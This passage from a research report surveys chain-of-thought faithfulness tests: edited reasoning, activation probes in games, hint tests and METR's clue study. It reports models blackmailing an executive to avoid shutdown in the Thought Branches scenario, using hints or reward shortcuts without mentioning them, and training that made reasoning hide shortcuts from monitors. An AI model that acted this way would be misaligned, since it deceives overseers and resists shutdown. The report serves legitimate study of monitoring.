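| What the model writes next | Guess | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
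| Accepts the exclusion | 324 | The sentence probably affected the guess, if 324 is less common without it |
| Questions the exclusion | 142 | The model used the sentence but rejected it |
| Doesn't mention it | 142 | The model ignored the sentence or corrected it without saying so |
| Accepts the exclusion | 142 | The guess contradicts the reasoning, so something else probably produced it |

A model may silently correct edited reasoning. Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted answers into models' earlier messages that went against the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these answers as foreign and never wrongly flagged a genuine one. Models also often returned to their usual preference without reporting a problem. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether they flagged the text, while a conflict with their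 preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Writing an edit in the model's own style may therefore make the model less likely to report the edit, but no more likely to follow it.

Models are worse at recognising edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open-weight models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models detected changes only slightly better than chance, and often no better. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5–89.5% of cases, but they could rarely locate a deleted or reworded step. The researchers couldn't test the leading closed models, whose interfaces don't let users supply the start of the reasoning.

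These results are compatible with those of von Recum and colleagues, because a model can correct a wrong deduction without suspecting that someone else wrote it. For a guessing game, correcting the deduction matters more than detecting the edit. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they noticed an edit, so looking for unprompted doubts in the text is better than asking.

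The tester should also insert a true sentence, such as "So there must be a 4 in the code", in the same place. If this changes the guesses too, the interruption itself may be the cause. Rewording is a less reliable control than it seems. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, about 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning expressed doubt, but only about 8% after rewording. Accuracy also fell, although the content was the same.

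### Using text the model wrote itself

The best answer to the objection is to let the model write the false deduction itself. The tester stops the reasoning at a fixed point, has the model continue from there many times, and selects the continuations whose next sentence wrongly rules out 1. The tester then compares the guesses in those continuations with the guesses in the others.

Comparing continuations of the same text is better than comparing complete runs that contain the mistake, because complete runs may have differed earlier in ways that affected both the mistake and the guess. When every continuation starts from the same text, the next sentence depends only on chance. However, the tester needs a model that makes the mistake often enough to collect examples.

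*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of resampling with handwritten edits. The models played an AI assistant that was about to be shut down and could blackmail an executive. The researchers added sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other contexts, usually had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. Judging by an edit that fails to change a guess may therefore lead us to underestimate how much the model's own reasoning matters.

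Resampling also helps with deletion, because a model often restates a deleted idea later. If a tester deletes "there must be a 4", the model can deduce it again from the log. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning, then measured the effect of removing it. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. In a guessing game, a program could check whether each deleted deduction had returned.

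Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning from one prompt to another to study hints. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. As they added sentences, the hinted answer usually became gradually more common. They conclude that the hint had slanted the whole line of reasoning, and that the model hadn't simply chosen an answer and invented a justification.

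A tester could use this method with the file that names the secret. Suppose the model reads that the code is 142, never mentions the file, and writes several sentences before guessing 142. The tester measures how often a copy of the model with the same log but no file guesses 142, first with none of those sentences and then adding a few at a time. If the rate rises steadily before the text names a code, the file has influenced the earlier reasoning. If the rate doesn't change until the text names 142, the earlier sentences played little part in the choice.

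## Comparing stated beliefs with beliefs read from activations

A researcher who can run a model on their own computers can look for its beliefs in its activations as well as its text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from the activations. If a model writes that its opponent probably holds a low card, but a probe on its activations predicts a high one, the model may not have based its move on the belief it stated.

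### How to train a probe

To build a probe for the opponent's card, the tester runs the model through many poker hands and records its activations just before it acts. Each record is a long list of numbers, h. The probe calculates a score for every possible card,

scores = Wh + b,

and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b, but not the model, until the probe gives high probabilities to the cards that opponents really held. The tester then measures its accuracy on new hands.

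Games suit this method because the program that deals the cards supplies an exact label for every position. Labels for open-ended text are less reliable. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used keywords to label a model's written conclusions as right or wrong. These labels created a signal that a probe could detect, but the signal partly reflected the wording of the answers.

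Even with exact labels, a probe may compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small model on over two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the type of hand (a pair, for example) about 80% of the time, and a more flexible probe about 98%. But the type follows from the cards, so the flexible probe could have computed part of its answer from activations that recorded only the cards.

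### Five hidden facts in three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu compared linear probes with the stated beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used three kinds of game:

- In the matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model isn't told.
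- Their version of Kuhn poker has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue, and the secret is one of 16 listed words.

The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. To get the stated belief, the researchers gave the model the same history and asked a direct question, such as which card Player 0 most likely held. The model had to reply with only the answer.

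| Game | Hidden fact | Test games | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | How often the opponent plays A | 800 | Probe |
| Matrix games | The equilibrium (strategies that neither player can improve on alone) | 800 | Probe |
| Kuhn poker | An opponent's card | 400 | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | 230 | Stated belief |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | 230 | Probe |

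The paper plots the scores but doesn't give the numbers. It reports that the probes clearly beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer, while some stated beliefs barely beat the latter.

The probes did worse when the model had to combine several inferences. In another set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, so guessing would be right half the time. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, and the model only had to compare these with the opponent's past moves. Probes on the larger models identified the type over 75% of the time. In the second version, each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the third, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out the equilibrium strategies first. Accuracy levelled off or fell further, sometimes almost to chance.

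Perfect accuracy wasn't possible in these games. In the paper's sample prompt for the easiest version, one type plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. After seeing eight rounds, even an ideal reasoner would name the right type only about 85% of the time. But lack of evidence doesn't seem to explain why the second version was harder, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, did better on it than on the first. A more flexible probe on the open models showed the same decline as the linear one.

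The beliefs read by the probes also responded less well to new evidence as play went on. The researchers correlated each change in the probe's probabilities with the change that the new evidence justified. This correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in the other two. A tester should therefore compare probes and stated beliefs turn by turn, because an average over the whole game would hide the decline.

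### Do models know more than they say?

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models form accurate beliefs that their verbal answers don't faithfully reflect. But the probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled games, about 2,600 in the main matrix experiments and 1,300 in poker, while the models answered without any examples.

The probe's training data could matter a great deal in poker, where all three players were copies of the same model. From 1,300 labelled hands, a probe could learn how that model bets when it holds a high card, but the model itself never saw those hands. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, by Ilanyan and Jain, compared 1,084 stated beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B with two calculations, one from the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The stated beliefs were slightly closer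 to the calculation from the cards alone. A probe that had learned what bets indicate about a player's hand could be more accurate than such beliefs, even if the model had never drawn the same conclusion.

The exception in the table supports this concern. The researchers say they couldn't train an ordinary probe for the secret word because the words have no natural order. A more basic obstacle is that a probe would have almost no examples to learn from, since the 1,168 games cover 73 categories of 16 words and each word is the secret about once. Instead, they compared the activations with the model's own numerical representation of each word and took the closest match. Asking the model worked better in this case, the only one where the internal reading used labelled examples just to choose a layer of the network. But this is a single case, and the method was cruder than a trained probe.

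The researchers ran two controls to test whether the probes were computing the beliefs themselves instead of reading them from the activations. In the first, they trained a linear predictor on what the model could observe, including past moves, payoffs and the descriptions of the two types, but not on its activations. On Llama, this predictor estimated the opponent's probability of playing A nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe may have been reading little more than a record of past moves. For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the predictor did no better than chance, while the probe did much better.

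That is good evidence that Llama's activations contain more than a copy of the prompt. But a linear predictor can't calculate either of these facts from raw observations, so a more flexible predictor trained on the same observations would be a tougher comparison. The researchers also ran this control only on the matrix games, so it doesn't address the concern about poker.

The second control measured how many bits it takes to send the opponents' types to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn to read the activations. Having the activations reduced the total by about 46% for Llama, 45% for Qwen3 and 17% for GPT-OSS-20B. The reductions would have been small if the probes had needed most of the training data to learn the answer.

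Neither control tests the stated beliefs more fairly. Villuri and colleagues did this on a logic task with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They asked the model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It said yes every time, although only half of them did.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 50.0% |
| Using the model's yes and no probabilities, with one fitted threshold | 81.0% |
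| Asking after four worked examples | 81.4% |
| Letting the model reason first | 90.2% |
| Probe | 89.8% |

The model usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid than when it was invalid, but the probability was so high in both cases that it always answered "yes". Raising the probability required for a "yes" closed most of the accuracy gap with the probe without using the activations, and letting the model reason before answering closed it entirely.

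A tester could make a similar correction in poker, where Sobotka and colleagues already recorded the probability that the model gave to each card. Until someone does, we don't know how much of the probes' lead would remain after the correction. We can't infer this from the logic results, because they come from a different task and from models of at most 8 billion parameters.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every game when they could reason first, although nobody outside the companies could compare their answers with their activations. The gap in the open models was measured on one-line answers, so it provides little evidence about whether a chain of thought written before a move would be faithful.

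### Information that the model may not use

To test whether the models used the beliefs the probes had found, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to their activations, for example to push the probe's reading towards a higher card. They then compared the models' action probabilities with those produced when the opponent really held such a card.

In the matrix games, steering moved the models' choices towards the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For GPT-OSS-20B in poker, it did no better than chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt affected the choices more than leaving the belief implicit, but didn't consistently improve payoffs. Text also had more influence than an internal representation in the grid experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*.

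The models may use their beliefs even though steering had only a weak effect. In the paper's sample matrix game, B earns more points than A whatever the opponent does (9.6 against 4.2, or 7.9 against 4.4), so the model's belief about the opponent should not affect its choice. If all four of the model's payoffs are random and independent, half of all games will have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. If the steering trials included such games, even a model that used its beliefs perfectly would often have had no reason to change its choice.

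The probe may also have found a by-product of the process that chose the move. Sobotka and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that the model still failed to use accurate information available to it. They also point out that the open models earned less in the matrix games than they would have by playing the best reply to the probe's estimate. This is a fair argument about how well the models played, but judging faithfulness requires knowing whether the model used the information that the probe reads. If it didn't, a stated belief that disagrees with the probe may be the one that led to the move.

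Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found unused information of this kind in models predicting sequences generated by a hidden process. A probe could read information in earlier layers that later layers bypassed. In the matrix games, the opponent's type was still readable in the final layers. For Llama, it became much easier to read around layer 30, and the model's choice became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. That order is consistent with the belief influencing the choice, but doesn't prove it.

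Models can also choose well when a probe recovers little about the opponent's type from their activations. In a version of the three tests where the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time in the third test and Qwen3 86%, although the opponent's type was hardest to recover in that test. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen an action directly from the past moves and payoffs. If so, an explanation such as "this is the second type, so I'll play A" would describe a step the model had skipped, even if the type and the action were both right.

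The name of the action also affected Llama's choice. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. It still favoured the letter A when the researchers listed B first. An explanation that mentioned only the opponent's behaviour would omit this influence.

### A stronger test

A better test would use positions where the stated belief and the probe reading call for different moves. Suppose A pays 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B pays 3 and 5. If the opponent plays A with probability p, the average payoffs are

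- for A: 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p;
- for B: 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p.

A is therefore better when p is above one-half. If the model states that p is 0.3 but the probe reads 0.7, B is better under the stated belief and A is better under the probe reading.

The tester then swaps the payoffs of the two actions, so that each belief favours the other letter. If the stated belief and the probe reading stay the same, and the model chooses A before the swap and B after it, its moves fit the probe reading both times. Neither a preference for one letter nor a probe that only detected the letter the model was about to choose can explain that result. The tester can repeat this over many positions and count how often the moves fit each belief.

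Predicting the model's moves from a probe doesn't show that the model uses the belief the probe reads, because a model that went directly from past moves to a good action would also tend to agree with an accurate probe. The tester also has to change the internal belief and check whether the move and the stated belief change. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) similarly alters the internal signal for a decision that a model has encoded before it starts reasoning, to see how the reasoning changes. In the matrix game, the tester would steer the activations before the model writes anything, then let it reason and choose a move.

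| Move | Stated belief | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The internal belief affects both, as one would expect if the statement is faithful |
| Changes | Stays the same | The statement leaves out something that affected the move |
| Stays the same | Changes to match | The internal belief affects what the model says but not what it does |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model doesn't use this information, or the steering was ineffective |

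As a control, the tester should add a random change of the same size to the activations, since any large disturbance might alter a move. Even if steering changes both the move and the statement, it could affect them by separate routes. Editing the stated belief, as in the tests of reasoning text, would show whether the move depends on what the model wrote.

### Reading a candidate set or a host's secret

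No published study appears to have read the candidate set of a Wordle or Mastermind player from its activations. The closest work is *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), in which a hidden variable with eight possible states influenced the text a model learned from. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the probabilities an ideal observer would give each state, rather than to predict the true state. The probe recovered a noisy version of those probabilities. In one control model, it matched them poorly but still identified the true state more often than chance. Identifying the hidden state more often than chance is therefore not enough to show that a model has the beliefs the evidence supports.

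In the 24-code game, the tester also has to choose whether to train the probe to predict the secret or the candidate set, which is the set of codes still consistent with the log. When only 142 and 324 remain, a probe trained to predict the secret would be right only half the time, even if it perfectly recovered what the log implies. Training the probe on the candidate set avoids this problem, but the tester still needs to compare the probe with a predictor given only the log, because the log determines the candidate set.

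Researchers have read a host's secret word from the activations of models that learned the word in training. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used models trained to play Taboo, in which the host gives hints about a word without saying it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained on a different word. The method identified patterns of activations that appeared in the trained version but not in the original model, then found the closest words in the model's vocabulary to each pattern. In 17 versions, the secret word was among the four closest words for at least one pattern, and in 12 of those it was the closest.

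Some activation readings could show a tester that a model is hiding a word, but not which word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns activations into written descriptions, also counted terms such as "secret word", "hint" and "guessing game". These terms appeared for every Taboo version of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

A Taboo model has the same secret in every game. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* points out that a host that has to choose a new word each time has made no choice specific to that game for a probe to read until it writes the word down. A probe could still detect a habit of choosing certain words.

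A probe is more useful when the host has written a word in private reasoning that it can still read, because the written word supplies the label. The tester can then check whether the probe still finds that word when the host answers later questions. If the word is "apple", the tester could also steer the activations towards "pear" to test whether the answers depend on what the probe reads.

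## What games and open-ended tasks each reveal

Most research on faithfulness uses tasks with no hidden state, such as exam questions and mathematics problems. For a question about a patient's treatment, for example, no program can list everything a model could justifiably conclude, so researchers have no candidate set to check its claims against. Instead, they usually add something to the prompt that should influence the answer, then check whether the model mentions it.

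### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they built biases into prompts, for example by including worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

A typical hint test now has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the model's answer, say A.
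2. Ask it again with a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases where the model's answer changes to C.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Some of those answers would have changed without the hint, because models don't always answer the same way twice. Suppose that out of 100 questions with four options each, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 6 move to one of the other two. If unrelated changes are spread evenly over the options, about 3 of the 30 would have moved anyway, and the hint accounts for the other 27.

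In 2025, Anthropic tested how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints they had used. Claude did so 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. When the hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

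A hint test gives direct evidence that the hint influenced the model's answer, which a game's log alone can't provide. But the test measures only whether the model acknowledges that influence. If the hint is a professor's opinion, a model can write that the professor is probably right, add a page of false chemistry, and still have its reasoning counted as faithful.

### Newer models and disagreeing judges

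Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was 35.5% when the hint was presented as the model's own earlier answer and 53.9% when it was presented as someone's opinion.

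A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a tester who sees only the final answer will find far fewer acknowledgements.

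The scores also depend on who or what reads the text. Young reports that three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints phrased as an opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the poker study, too, the parser produced most of the apparent mismatches.

According to Anthropic's reports, later Claude models hardly used such hints any more, which would leave too few cases to score. Researchers reran the test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But for these and most of the other recent closed models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions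 of the hints.

The rerun also failed to reproduce the 2025 results for R1. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than before, and its reasoning seemed far more faithful. The choice of judge explains part of the difference, because Claude 3 Opus rated the same transcripts as much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

All thirty models acknowledged the wrong hints they followed more often than the right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from models solving a problem on the second attempt without needing the right hint. Removing questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. Young cites an earlier study in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A wrong hint conflicts with what the model would otherwise work out, so the model may have more reason to discuss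 it.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They gave 4,834 pairs of comparison questions to 15 leading models and one model without chat training, and collected ten responses to each question. In each pair, the right answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, often giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs, and in one of those it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

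Models make ordinary mistakes too, so the researchers flagged a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. And that lean had to be towards the wrong answer on the question it did worse on.

| Model | Share of pairs flagged |
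|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.04% |

These rates aren't directly comparable to hint-test scores because they are shares of all the pairs, while hint-test scores cover only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model can also have a hidden preference without meeting all three conditions.

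The method resembles a fork test, with a fact about the world in place of a secret. It shows that no single stable rule produced both sets of answers, but it doesn't identify what produced them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that they could partly read the model's lean towards yes or no from its activations before it began reasoning. This supports their view that the model often settled on an answer and then found an argument for it. They describe consistent behaviour as necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it.

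They also studied hard mathematics problems, where models sometimes reached the right answer through a clearly illogical step presented as rigorous. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate run, the model classified it as illogical. In a guessing game, a program could identify such a step without using another model, by checking whether the candidates support the conclusion.

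### When the clue takes work to use

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested whether that mattered. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made three changes to the 2025 approach:

- It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, so the model couldn't easily guess.
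- It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue.
- It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One simply stated the answer, for example, while another gave it as the length of a phrase plus 4,002.

METR measured how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B could solve each clue without written reasoning, much as a tester would when choosing the size of a game. It then gave the models the problems and clues together. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and it may have mislabelled even those.

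This result depends on METR's "relaxed" definition of faithfulness, under which a model passes if it either shows the main steps or acknowledges the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model passes even though it invented the dream. When METR scored the runs by a strict definition, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

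Text that meets the relaxed definition can reveal a lot about how a model calculated its answer, but it may not reveal much about where the model got its information. Suppose a hidden file in the 24-code game gives the code as twice 71. A model that writes "71 × 2 = 142, so I'll guess 142" has shown its calculation but not where the 71 came from.

A careful reader would still be suspicious, because nothing in the game's log leads to 71. METR's other main result supports this. METR gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and the model's response, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that did and 96.2% of those that didn't.

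These rates would be less useful if clue use were rare. If 1 run in 100 used a clue, the detector would flag that run almost every time but would also flag about 4 of the other 99, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be right. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get enough data, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many clues more than 85% of the time.

METR's finding is good evidence that models show their work when they have to write out the steps to use a clue. But as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps, fewer clues will require it.

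### Unfaithful or incomplete?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) objects to the hint test itself. A network performs many calculations in parallel, and a written explanation has to compress them into a sequence of sentences. An explanation that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete, but what it includes may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

The researchers tested this on two Llama models and one Gemma model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the cases unfaithful. The researchers then applied other tests to the same cases, including one that trains the model to forget a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the texts they could examine contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

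That result shows that some of the content affected the model's answer. But the test counts a whole text as faithful if any one step passes, so a text could pass and still omit the reason the model changed its answer.

Their other main experiment gave the model more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that followed the hint. They then calculated the probability that at least one of k such responses would mention it. If n responses followed the hint and c of them mentioned it, that probability is

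1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Gemma and the professor hint, it reached nearly 90% at k = 16. For the Llama models it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples made almost no difference.

The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure rises with k whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it with probability 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. Yet 87% of responses would still omit it, and a person supervising the model would normally read only one. Gemma's result shows that the model could mention the hint, but it does not show that the model left the hint out for lack of space.

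Lack of space is also unlikely to be a general explanation, because the unfaithful texts in Anthropic's study were substantially longer than the faithful ones. But that study used much larger models, so its results don't rule out this explanation for the small models.

A stronger part of the objection is that a hint can influence an answer through text that never mentions the hint. The researchers found evidence that this accounts for part of the hint's effect. This fits with an experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which reasoning moved to a prompt without the hint still led towards the hinted answer. Such text affects the answer and isn't just added after the decision, but a reader still can't learn from it why the argument favours one answer.

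Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A tester who wants to know how the model narrowed six codes to two doesn't need to know which code it considered first. But if the model read the secret code from a hidden file, an explanation that presents its guess as a deduction is seriously misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

### How training can remove the mention

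Models can learn to use a hint without learning to mention it. Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models exploited the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. On a question about cancer risk, for example, a model might write a long argument that fish causes cancer without mentioning that a hint had pointed to fish.

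*Faithfulness as Information Flow* found a similar pattern in arithmetic problems with hints that were usually right. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model follow wrong hints much more often, but the model still rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention them substantially more often, and one of the changes also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

A model could learn to mention every hint it sees, so a higher rate of mentions doesn't by itself show that its reasoning has become more faithful. A tester should also count how often the model claims to have used a hint that had no effect on its answer.

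In other cases, the training itself discourages a model from mentioning its shortcuts, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

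Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone relying on the reasoning alone would have thought shortcuts were becoming slightly rarer.

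The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Developers can create such pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic did so more than once by training against written reasoning, while OpenAI seems to have avoided this. Redwood Research adds that preventing it wasn't a top priority at Anthropic because the company's current case for safety doesn't rely much on readable reasoning.

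Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it also looked for signs of them in the solutions. A game can provide a more exact record, such as a log showing whether the model opened a file containing the secret. Training a model on checks of the claims it makes in a game could cause a similar problem, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims.

### What each test can expose

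| | Guessing games | Hint tests | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester knows exactly | The secret, if there is one, and the candidate set if feedback is exact | The hint and where it points | The right answer to both questions |
| False deduction | Yes, claim by claim | Only if someone checks the argument | Sometimes, if the cited facts change |
| Ignored reasoning | Partly, through mismatched moves; editing the text gives better evidence | Only if the tester also edits the text | Only if the tester also edits the text |
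| Omitted influence | Only if it leaves a trace, such as too many right guesses | Yes, for the planted hint | Suggests one but doesn't identify it |
| Invented commitment | Yes, with a fork test | No | No |
| Cost of scoring | Low for moves; higher for claims in free text | A judge has to read each text | A judge labels many answers to each pair |
| Realism | Low, though the model acts over many turns | Low, because prompts rarely contain planted answers | Higher, because the questions are ordinary |
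| Motive to conceal | None for an ordinary guesser; strong in hidden-role games | Usually weak; stronger if using the hint seems forbidden | None obvious |

Neither kind of test can replace the other, as the rows on failures show. Shen and colleagues distinguish two causes of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, the model argues for an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look sensible but don't connect properly to the question or the answer.

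Games are best at exposing stated reasoning that doesn't match the evidence or the model's next move, because a program can check each claim against both. On a medical exam question, the tester would need an expert or another model to make the same checks, and different judges might disagree.

But post-hoc reasoning can pass all of those checks, for example when a model always picks the lowest remaining code and then invents a reason. A hint test is better suited to this failure because the tester controls a possible influence on the choice and can see whether the choice changes with it.

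Hint tests are also limited, because they expose only the influence that the tester planted. A model might acknowledge every hint from a professor, file or metadata tag and still never mention its preference for low numbers. Reversing questions or swapping the digits in a game can reveal an influence nobody planted, but the tester then has to work out what it was.

Putting a hint inside a game, as in the test with a hidden file, avoids one weakness of hint tests on exam questions, where a model that answers correctly after seeing a correct hint may have worked out the answer itself. In the game, when two codes are equally likely, better reasoning can't explain guesses that keep following the file.

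The game also makes omissions easier to interpret. Suppose the model writes "both codes are possible, so I'll pick one at random" but always follows the file. The incompleteness objection doesn't apply here, because the model has given a false account of how it chose. If the model writes only "I'll guess 142", it also leaves out the file but states nothing false. Testers should count these cases separately.

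None of these tests gives a model a realistic motive to hide something from the tester. An ordinary guesser gains nothing by hiding how it chose, and a werewolf has a reason to hide its role from the other players but not from a tester who reads its private notes. Anthropic's unauthorised-access hints come closer, because a model might expect disapproval for using them. But Claude mentioned those hints more often than the average hint, while R1 mentioned them less often, so we can't assume that this motive affects every model the same way.

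### Do game results predict results elsewhere?

No published study appears to have tested the same models on both a hidden-state game and a hint test to compare their scores. Separate studies used different prompts, settings and model versions, so comparing their results can only suggest how the two scores relate.

The few available comparisons suggest, discouragingly, that a model's result on one test may not carry over to another. In Anthropic's hint test, R1 seemed more faithful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 39% against 25%. On the reversed questions, Claude did better, with 2 flagged pairs against about 18 for R1. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude with reasoning which number it had secretly chosen, its answer changed on 71% of turns. The three tests measure different things, and two models are too few to establish a pattern, but calling Claude 3.7 Sonnet "faithful" or "unfaithful" based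 on one test would have been wrong on another.

Even within Young's hint test, acknowledgement rates varied greatly with the type of hint. If a model's acknowledgement rate for hints that give a professor's opinion doesn't predict its rate for hints that give its own earlier answer, its deductions in Mastermind are unlikely to predict either rate well.

There are reasons to expect some results from games to carry over to open-ended tasks. METR's results suggest that models show their steps when they need them, which could hold for long deductions in games as well as for complex clues. A model that overstates its conclusions in games might also do so in open-ended tasks. But most models have been trained extensively on mathematics and puzzles, with rewards for right answers, and their reasoning on such problems may differ from what they write when giving advice or working as agents.

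A direct test would use at least a dozen open-weight models whose full reasoning the tester can read. Each model would do three tasks:

- play a guessing game in which a program checks its claims and moves;
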